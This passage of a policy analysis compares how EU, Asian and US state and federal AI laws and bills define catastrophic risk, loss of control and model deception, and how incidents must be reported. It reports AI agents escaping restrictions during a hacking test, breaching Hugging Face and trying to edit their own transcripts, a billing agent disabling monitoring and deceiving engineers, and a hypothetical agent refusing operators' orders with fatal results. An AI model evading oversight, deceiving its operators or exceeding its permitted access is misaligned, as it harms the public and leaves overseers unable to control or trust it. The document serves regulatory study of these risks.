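The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, and the Commission can add other models. According to *Recital 114*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should run the necessary evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market.

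A company that doesn't sign has to show another adequate way of meeting these duties, an arrangement that Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* calls "comply or explain". It could organise its risks differently and have no category named loss of control, but it would still need to persuade the AI Office that it had dealt with that danger. The Office would probably start with the four specified risks.

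A company that signs the Code can still face enforcement, because under the European Commission's final text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The main advantage of signing is that the company knows in advance what the Office expects to see.

### What the AI Office can test itself

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use the Commission's powers of investigation. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying, when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

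These powers extend beyond the four specified risks. The Office could test a model for large-scale discrimination if it had grounds to think this was a systemic risk, even if the provider had decided otherwise. It could also test for sabotage as a route to loss of control, and it has a clearer legal basis for doing so than the British or American evaluators have.

The Act does not require the Office to test any particular model or approve it before release. The Office normally receives a signatory's full report only when the model goes on sale, and a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Much of what the Office knows about a new model will therefore depend on what the developer chose to test. The Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, so it will have to choose which of those tests to repeat.

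### How the EU can change the list

The Commission has several ways to revise the rules, and they affect different parts of the system.

| Means | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Code | The specified risks, their definitions and signatories' commitments | The Act's definition of systemic risk |
| Commission guidelines | How the Commission interprets that definition for all providers | The Act itself, or a court's reading of it |
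| Delegated acts | The compute threshold and other criteria for which models the rules cover | The definition of systemic risk, or the Code's list |
| Amendment of the Act | All of the above | Nothing in EU legislation, but Parliament and member states must agree |

Reviewing the Code is the most direct way to add a risk. Oliver and colleagues explain that the AI Office can encourage updates in response to new technology, standards, social changes or emerging risks. But signatories have to sign the updates, so if the drafters made sabotage a fifth specified risk, a company could keep following the old version and argue that it already met its legal duties.

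Guidelines would avoid that problem. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its guidelines, because every provider must apply the same definition of systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. Guidelines could, for example, explain that covert damage to a company's own safety research can count as a systemic risk. But they do not bind the courts, and the Commission could not use them to remove the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

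The Act lets the Commission update the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and some documentation requirements through delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Such an update could bring a smaller but dangerous model under the rules, though it would not name any new risk for the developer to test for.

The Commission can also make the Code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, a rule for putting a law into practice. In the longer term, a harmonised technical standard may replace the Code, and the people who write the standard would then have a large say in how companies assess each risk. Anyone who wants sabotage to stay in the rules would have to make the case again to them.

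### China, Japan and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers a much wider range of risks than the EU's four. It divides them into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. They include discrimination, job losses, emotional dependence on AI, and AI escaping human control.

The framework also warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is closer to what the EU calls CBRN risk, since the danger is that people who could use this knowledge will get it. Readers who count mentions of "loss of control" in the Chinese text could therefore confuse misuse by people with dangers from the model itself.

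It is guidance rather than law, and it does not require developers to define tiers or send a report to an evaluator before release. Its breadth is still evidence that concern about control extends beyond the governments that signed the Seoul statement.

The 2024 evaluation guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute lists ten perspectives, including toxic output, disinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality. None is specifically about loss of control or sabotage. An evaluator could examine some misaligned behaviour under robustness or unintended use, but the guide is better suited to checking whether a business can safely offer an AI product than whether a model would undermine its developer.

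South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, has a broader brief. The government set it up to deal with risks from the technology's limitations, human misuse and loss of control over AI. This statement of purpose is less specific than the British research agenda about what the staff will measure.

### Joint tests of agents

Japan, South Korea and Singapore also work with the EU, Britain and others in an international network of public AI evaluators, which does not include China. In July 2025 the network published its first joint tests of AI agents. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cybersecurity.

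The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently across countries and languages. An agent can look safe in English and fail in another language, or one institute's grader can accept behaviour that another's would reject. Solving these problems would help governments test for almost any risk on their lists.

The institutes mostly tested for misuse and ordinary reliability. If a criminal tricks an agent into leaking a customer's records, the agent has failed a security test but hasn't committed sabotage. To adapt the exercise to sabotage, the institutes would have to give agents legitimate work that included a chance to disable monitoring or corrupt a result, and agree on which actions counted as sabotage. They would also need many more runs than a comparison of methods typically uses.

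## How do laws for AI developers define catastrophic risk?

The EU and Asian governments mostly describe in words how serious an AI risk must be, while American state legislators have added numerical thresholds. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of three ways, one of which is a model evading control. All three laws also require companies to report some much smaller incidents.

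### California's definition

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale above. This definition includes dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

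The two measures of harm are separate. An accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 20 would fall one person short of the threshold, even if it also caused $900 million of damage.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as years of unfair loan decisions. It is harder to apply to a fast campaign with many victims. If an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of a million bank accounts over a weekend, the total would be $2 billion. But SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether the thefts counted as one incident or a million.

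The model must also cause the harm by doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

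The weapons route covers misuse, while the second route can cover misuse or misalignment, because it applies whether a criminal started the agent or the agent acted on its own. The second route also lets a court compare the model's conduct with a human crime without deciding whether software can be guilty of one. The comparison works less well when an agent causes a death that would be called careless if a person had caused it, because that person would more likely be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list.

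The second route has another gap. If hackers closely supervise a model as it attacks a power grid, the attack has meaningful human supervision, and the model has not evaded its user's control. The attack could cost $2 billion and still fall outside all three routes. This is odd, because the lawmakers who wrote the law listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their concerns.

The control route is the closest to misalignment. A model can meet it without deceiving anyone or having a goal of its own, and evading its user's control counts even if its developer can still stop it. The legislators listed loss of control in their findings among the dangers that could come from "malicious uses and malfunctions". The *International AI Safety Report* also treats it as a malfunction.

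SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What the definition makes companies do

The most demanding requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds, reduce the risk and use outside assessors. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff described an earlier version of the bill as "light-touch" because it set no particular standards for these frameworks. A company must describe how it assesses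 the risk that a model will evade control, but it can choose which test to use.

The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. These requirements are the part of the law most relevant to sabotage inside an AI company, since they apply before any customer has used the model.

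The definition also limits what companies can say in public, because a frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

A year before SB 53, the California Legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It defined "critical harm" rather than catastrophic risk. It set the financial threshold at $500 million, half that of SB 53, and used the phrase "mass casualties" without giving a number.

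The bill defined several routes to harm more broadly. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, so the supervised attack on a power grid would have qualified. Unsupervised conduct counted if it matched almost any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including some careless killings. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

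SB 1047 did not list evasion of control separately, so a developer reading the list would not have seen it named as something to assess. A disaster caused by a model that escaped its developer would probably still have been covered, under either unsupervised conduct or the catch-all. SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it is clearer about this risk because it names evasion of control explicitly.

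The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. SB 53 instead requires companies to describe and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but did not object to any particular route to harm. He praised the federal AI Safety Institute for its work on "demonstrable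 risks", a phrase the Trump administration used for the institute's successor the following June.

SB 53 only partly met his objection. It dropped the test of training cost but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it still doesn't cover small, dangerous models. The legislators acknowledged that such models might need another law. They also told the California Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. All three concern which models and companies the law covers, so California has a regular procedure for updating the threshold for models but not the list of dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk.

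### New York and Illinois

New York legislators originally passed a different definition. Their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. The compromise used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

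The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which made the agreed changes, has the same thresholds, single-incident rule and three routes as SB 53. The main difference is that California's legislators gave loss of control as an example of their concerns in their findings, while New York's referred only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". New York's definition still includes evasion of control, but its findings give a judge less help in interpreting it.

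JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text that predates the final act, adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor would check whether a company had followed the rules on frameworks and transparency, not whether its model evades control.

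Agreement among the three states helps companies, which can use one framework for all of them. It is weak evidence that the definition is right, because New York largely took its text from California, and Illinois's wording is almost the same. Any gap in California's definition, such as its failure to cover supervised cyberattacks, is now in all three laws.

New York and Illinois do have a way to reconsider the list. Officials in both states must write annual reports that include any recommended updates to the law, and the recommendations aren't limited to particular definitions. New York's reports start in 2028, and Illinois's start by 2029.

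### A second, lower bar for incidents

If companies had to report only catastrophes, the state would usually learn about them from the news. California's legislators wanted reports to help the government notice "ongoing and emerging risks" and respond as dangerous capabilities appear. They therefore wrote a separate definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
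- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds of incident, and the fourth requires no injury. New York and Illinois use the same four kinds. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

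*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments reduced the warning signs companies have to report. Stolen weights and loss of control now count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The threshold for a catastrophe also fell, from more than 100 deaths in the earlier bill to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so companies have to plan for somewhat smaller disasters.

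SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition for whistleblowers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, and it counts theft of weights even if the only harm is property loss. An event can therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules without the company having to report it.

### The deception clause

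The fourth trigger is the closest any of these laws comes to covering sabotage by a model, but an event must meet several conditions to qualify.

The model must deceive its developer. The billing agent from the first section probably would not qualify, because it switched off its customer's monitoring and misled the customer's engineers. The same conduct might qualify if it happened inside the company that built the model. AISI's July incident probably would not either, because the agent deceived a volunteer who maintained a software project.

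The deception must be aimed at controls or monitoring. A model that secretly gives its developer bad research advice is deceptive, but if it doesn't tamper with logs or permissions, a company could argue that the model has not subverted controls or monitoring.

The conduct must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk under the main definition. The company doesn't need to find that anyone was harmed, but it must connect the deception to a possible disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Two companies could easily disagree about whether one disabled alarm is enough to meet this requirement.

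Finally, the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". When Anthropic's researchers told models to sabotage their work and hide it, a successful attempt was a test result. The exclusion makes sense because, if companies had to report every such result to the state as an incident, officials would receive many reports of staged events, and the companies that tested most thoroughly would look the most dangerous. The exclusion's weakness is that a test can have real consequences, as happened several times in the summer of 2026.

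### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte followed it in July with a narrower bill on frontier AI, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both borrow heavily from California, but each makes important changes to the definitions. The FRONTIER Act is the first of these texts to list cyber weapons alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

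| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm** | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Same as the states | Same as the states |
| **Single incident** | Not required | Required | Not required | Required |
| **Help with weapons** | CBRN, if it results in mass casualties | CBRN, at expert level | CBRN, if the help is not publicly available | CBRN and cyber, if the help is not publicly available |
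| **Unsupervised conduct** | A wide range of crimes | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same as the states | Same as the states |
| **Evasion of control** | No separate route | Included | Included | Included |
| **Other grave harm** | Included | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Adding cyber weapons would partly close the gap for supervised hacking. If a model helped hackers develop a weapon against the power grid, and that help was not publicly available, the hackers' supervision of the model would no longer exclude the attack from the definition. But the bill's definitions do not explain what a cyber weapon is, and a court might not apply the term to a stolen password or a persuasive email.

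The June draft had the simplest list of incidents. A company would have to treat unauthorised access to weights, any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", or loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one was injured. The draft had no deception clause, but it would often have covered a model that deceived its way past monitoring, because a mitigation measure would have failed. The drawback is that companies might also have had to report trivial events, such as a filter missing one dangerous question.

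In July Obernolte revised the FRONTIER Act's incident triggers, replacing the failure of mitigation measures with California's second and fourth triggers, which are harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it. He kept the other two triggers without requiring injury, so "loss of control of such model" is an incident by itself. Because the bill's list of definitions does not include loss of control, a company would have to decide for itself how serious or lasting the loss must be.

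Under both the June draft and the July bill, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The July bill would apply this assessment to the largest developers. The risk that a model evades control is difficult to assess this way, because an assessor could reach almost any conclusion by choosing a different estimate of its probability.

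The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not change the definition of catastrophic risk. To add a risk after passing the bill, Congress would have to amend the law.

### Containment and self-improvement

The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, three days after OpenAI's monitoring flagged the Hugging Face breach. Much of its wording comes from the June draft and from California law. In August there was a push to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer runs it.

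The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a gap that such an addition could fill. California requires a company's framework to address models that evade oversight during internal use, but the Act's list of required framework contents has no equivalent item. The Act does require a company to decide whether to use a model internally, and to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, but a company could do both and still leave an agent with an open internet connection.

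In November Trahan outlined a revision that would add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. If it were added as a fourth route to catastrophic risk, it would count only if a company could foresee a link to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Faster research does not injure anyone directly, so companies could dispute that link for years. If self-improvement were a reportable incident instead, the government could learn about it before any harm, but the law would have to specify how much of the research an AI system must do before it counts. The EU's drafters had similar trouble deciding where to put automated research, which they moved twice between drafts.

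Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and a draft bill from Anthropic, a developer that would be subject to such a law. SB 1047 had already proposed a compulsory off switch. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly stop the training and every copy under its control, while considering whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI's difficulty during the Hugging Face breach was that it took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing.

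### An invented accident with 12 deaths

Suppose an AI agent runs the cooling system at a chemical plant. It calculates that a safety valve is slowing production, so it keeps the valve shut. The resulting explosion kills 12 workers and causes $300 million in damage, but nobody else is seriously hurt.

This accident is too small to be a catastrophe under any of the state laws. It has less than a quarter of the required victims and less than a third of the required damage, and the two cannot be combined to reach a threshold. The developer might still have to treat it as evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the same agent also runs a plant beside a crowded school, a similar explosion there could foreseeably kill more than 50 people.

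Whether the developer must report the accident depends on what happened before the explosion. If the operators ordered the agent to open the valve and it refused, they had lost control of it, and 12 people died as a result. That meets the third trigger in California, and would meet it in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. If nobody gave an order and the agent misjudged the pressure, the company could call the accident an ordinary malfunction. The state laws do not define "loss of control", so a regulator might disagree, but it would have to argue the point.

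The second trigger probably would not settle the question. It covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which more naturally means that a catastrophe has happened. But a regulator could argue that a danger big enough to kill more than 50 people had materialised, even though it killed only 12.

If the agent had also sent the operators false pressure readings, that would not meet the deception trigger, because the agent would have deceived a customer rather than its developer. But the false readings would make loss of control easier to establish, since people who receive them cannot reliably direct the system.

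Under SB 1047, the classification of the 12 deaths as critical harm would have depended on whether they were "mass casualties", since the damage was below $500 million. The bill also had a simpler test for incidents, which covered a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The agent's closing of the valve could have qualified even if nobody had told it to stop. Under the EU's Code, the deaths alone would normally require a report within ten days.

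### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force, but the New York and Illinois laws were not.

The agents' conduct fits two of the routes to catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and they evaded their developer's limits. The breach was not itself a catastrophe, because it caused no known deaths or injuries and no known loss near $1 billion, but it could show that a catastrophic risk exists.

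California's first and third triggers do not apply without an injury, and the second does not apply without harm from a catastrophic risk, which leaves only the trigger for deception. Some agents disguised their actions and looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, which OpenAI could have used to check what they had done. A regulator could reasonably call this an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, which is meant to mark answers rather than control anyone.

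The exclusion for evaluations could then decide the case. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. The breach happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so on a close reading the exclusion does not apply. A company could argue that a test that rewards agents for breaking into systems is also designed to bring out the tricks they use. The close reading fits the words better, but even under that reading a regulator would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

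If OpenAI had designed the same exercise to test whether agents would hide from their monitors, the exclusion would almost certainly have applied. Even if the agents had attacked the same company and disguised the same actions, OpenAI would probably have had no incident to report under SB 53. The legislators seem to have assumed that a test's effects would stay inside the lab. They could fix this by limiting the exclusion to evaluations that affect no outside system.

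If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, it had until 3 August to report it. The public may never learn from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law and the annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymous.

| Text | 12 deaths and $300 million | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Incident, if the agent's unrequested act demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Probably an incident, since controls failed and there was no exclusion for tests |
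| **California, New York and Illinois** | Incident if it involved loss of control | Incident only if the deception clause applies |
| **Great American AI Act draft** | Incident if a safeguard failed or control was lost | Incident, because safeguards failed |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Incident if it involved loss of control | Incident if a temporary loss of control counts, or if the deception clause applies |

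The table applies the New York and Illinois definitions as if those laws had been in force. For the FRONTIER Act, the result depends heavily on which definition of loss of control a regulator adopts. OpenAI's situation in early July would fit the EU Code's definition quite well, but not the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI contained its agents. The federal bill's exclusion for evaluations would not matter, because it applies only to deception. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, so if investigators found that the agents had accessed a frontier model's weights without permission, that would be an incident too.

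### Laws that describe the behaviour without naming it

The definitions in the three state laws, and the duties based on them, describe a model evading control, circumventing oversight, or using deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, but do not use the words "misalignment" or "sabotage". The federal bills' definitions also describe conduct instead of using those words. The EU AI Act comes slightly closer to naming misalignment in its recital about control and "alignment with human intent", but the explicit references to misalignment and to sabotage by models are in the voluntary Code.

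As with the federal guidance on control incidents, when a law describes conduct, investigators don't need to prove that an agent had a hidden goal. The word "sabotage" would also cover its older meaning, sabotage by people, so a company might report a disgruntled engineer under a rule written for models.

The disadvantage is that a description can leave out conduct that the broader word would have covered. Alignment researchers would call it sabotage if a model deliberately did poor work on the safety tests for its successor, even if it left every monitor running and hurt nobody. Under the state laws, the developer would have to consider such conduct when assessing internal use if the developer could foresee it leading to a catastrophe, but might never have to report that it had happened.

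## How can a statute set or change what a government evaluator must test?

State laws and federal bills on catastrophic risk mostly set duties for companies. Congress can also list the risks that the government's own testers must evaluate, but it has not yet done so for the Commerce Department's testing center. Officials can therefore change the center's priorities by issuing a new statement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

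On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for H.R. 9363, a bill that would put the center's work into law. The bill lists cyber and CBRN risks. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, drafted an amendment that would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage", but she withdrew it.

### What different wording does with a new risk

Legislators can draft a list of risks in several ways, and most bills combine two or more of them.

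| Drafting choice | What happens when a new risk appears |
|---|---|
| Closed list | The evaluator has no duty to test for it, and perhaps no authority, until the legislature amends the law. |
| "Including" list | The evaluator may test for it if it fits the general words before "including", but doesn't have to. |
| Catch-all left to the director | The director can add it at once, refuse to add it, or add it and later drop it. |
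| Definition changed by rule | Officials can bring new kinds of model under the law. The list of risks usually stays the same. |
| Duty to report new capabilities | Legislators hear about it and decide whether to act. |
| Sunset | The programme ends on a fixed date, so legislators must reconsider the list by then or lose it. |

In American statutes, "means" usually introduces a complete list and "including" introduces examples. If a law lets a center test for "risks to national security, including cyberattack", the center can also test for sabotage by a model, as long as the center's director can explain how such sabotage threatens national security.

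An open list therefore lets an evaluator add risks but puts little pressure on it to do so. The center's current list is open, yet officials have added no risk to it since June 2025. If a statute named sabotage as a risk the center must evaluate, members of Congress could ask the director at a hearing what the center had done about it.

Naming a risk in a statute also has drawbacks. Researchers may change what they mean by a term after legislators have written it into law, and testing for each named risk leaves fewer staff for the others. A catch-all clause avoids these problems, but a director can use it to drop a risk as easily as to add one.

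Congress has used a broad clause before. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in 2022, directs homeland security officials to assess catastrophic threats, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies. The clause on emerging technologies lets officials assess AI, although Congress did not name it. But the Act is about assessing and preparing for disasters, so officials could comply without testing any AI model for sabotage.

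### The two lists in H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte, who also wrote the FRONTIER Act, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Foushee among the bill's original sponsors. A draft of the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, has separate lists for security and for evaluation.

The center would have to help protect AI systems against the seven threats on the security list, most of which are things people do to a model. The threats include tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and model extraction (copying a model by studying its outputs).

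Under voluntary agreements with developers, the center would evaluate risks to "national security or economic security", including those related to cybersecurity or CBRN threats. The draft does not mention misalignment, sabotage or loss of control.

A director who wanted to test for sabotage could still find authority to do so. The director could call it a national security risk, because the list is open-ended. The center would also assess any "security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, and a tendency to disable monitoring is arguably a flaw. The director could also take any other action needed for the center's general activities, which include measuring AI risks. Another clause lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", but that adds systems to the center's work rather than risks. The director could leave all of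 these powers unused without breaking the law.

The bill would also let officials decide which systems count as "covered". They would have 180 days to publish a definition and could update it whenever the director thought appropriate. In the first draft, the Commerce Department would have written the definition alone. Obernolte's full replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require Commerce to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. This would give intelligence and cybersecurity officials more influence over which systems the center examines.

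Every year the Commerce Department would report to two congressional committees on new capabilities that could affect national or economic security. The report would include capabilities that the director expects AI systems could plausibly have in the coming years, so the department would not have to wait for an accident before reporting them. But the requirement covers capabilities, not propensities. The department would report that models had become better at disabling their monitors, but could leave out that they had only become more inclined to do so.

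The public might learn much less than Congress. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and could not release information from a company without the company's consent. The law would expire after five years.

### The amendment that listed both risks

The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the official record of the session, describes Foushee's amendment only as adding "AI Child Safety Assessments". The Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) described it similarly. Neither page indicates that the amendment had anything to do with misalignment.

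Foushee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) begins with two new entries for the security list, "Model misalignment" and "Model sabotage". Most of the text concerns children, and would have had the center assess AI systems that many minors use or that pose a heightened risk to them. The amendment would also have let the center evaluate systems from any country the director chose. This text dates from 24 June, the day before the session, and Foushee revised at least one of her other amendments, so the version she offered may have been different.

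Adding the two terms would have changed the director's duties as well as the bill's emphasis, because the director would have had to evaluate and improve security measures against every threat on that list. For misalignment, those measures might include monitoring an agent's actions and limiting its access to other systems, which is close to the work of the British institute's Control team. The amendment would not have added either risk to the list for voluntary evaluations, so the center might have examined a company's safeguards without measuring how often its model tried to bypass them.

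The amendment did not define either term, and "model sabotage" could mean sabotage by a model or sabotage of one. The list also includes "model tampering" and "model extraction", which people do to models, so a director could reasonably have chosen the older meaning, sabotage of a model. But the entry for misalignment suggests that the term meant sabotage by a model. A short definition that named the model as the saboteur would have removed the ambiguity.

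House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* confirms that Foushee offered the amendment and withdrew it, but neither party's record gives a reason. The withdrawal does not show that the committee rejected misalignment as a subject. Members withdrew several amendments that day, including two of Obernolte's own, and the children's provisions might have been the obstacle. Members also met before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so they lacked the strongest example of the behaviour the amendment described.

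### What the committee added

The committee approved three other changes to H.R. 9363 by voice vote. *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Whitesides, 2026) added "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the evaluation list. The center would test for this risk "as considered practicable and appropriate", which would give the director some discretion. The amendment also directed the center to assess trends in AI's ability to contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

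This is the closest the committee came to listing a danger from the model itself. An AI system that does its own research would have many opportunities to sabotage safety work, though it isn't necessarily misaligned.

Foster's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) added AI agent testing to the subjects on which the center would support voluntary standards. It describes agents as systems that take "self-directed actions in service of a goal specified by the user". The billing agent fits that description because its user gave it a goal. The standards could therefore cover what an agent does beyond its instructions, although the amendment does not require this.

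A separate amendment by Foushee added tests that advance the explainability and interpretability of AI systems. The bill already listed interpretability as a subject for standards. Interpretability matters for misalignment because testers could use it to look for deception that does not show in a model's answers or written reasoning.

The committee put off the question of funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million Congress had provided for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's 15-person limit on hiring technical experts.

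The center's budget limits how much of a list it can test. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a case and cost roughly $500,000 for one model in one scenario. The whole $20 million would pay for about 40 such measurements and leave nothing for salaries. Many tests are shorter and cheaper, but a director with this budget would have good reason to do the named duties first.

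The committee also approved two related bills that could help the center learn about new risks. H.R. 9333 would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. An amendment by Foushee to H.R. 9334, a workforce bill, would support outside research on methods for testing AI.

H.R. 9363 had not moved past the committee's vote by early August, according to Modern Action, a website that explains bills. Members of Congress mostly responded to the July breach by proposing duties for developers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that one bill would require companies to be able to shut down a model immediately. Representative Subramanyam, a member of the science committee, wanted advice on how to put containment into law without relying on companies to volunteer, according to Defense One (2026).

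### Two bills that would make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a much tougher system nine months before the House committee met. Their bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

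The senators listed loss of control and scheming separately in the bill's definition of an adverse incident. They described seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario, including a system that pursues unintended goals, changes its safety limits without permission, or subverts oversight or shutdown. Scheming means behaviour intended to deceive designers or operators, for example by hiding abilities. The bill covers much of what "misalignment" and "sabotage" mean, though it uses neither word.

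The billing agent would meet both definitions because it deceived the customer's engineers, who operated it. California's deception clause, by contrast, covers only deception of the developer.

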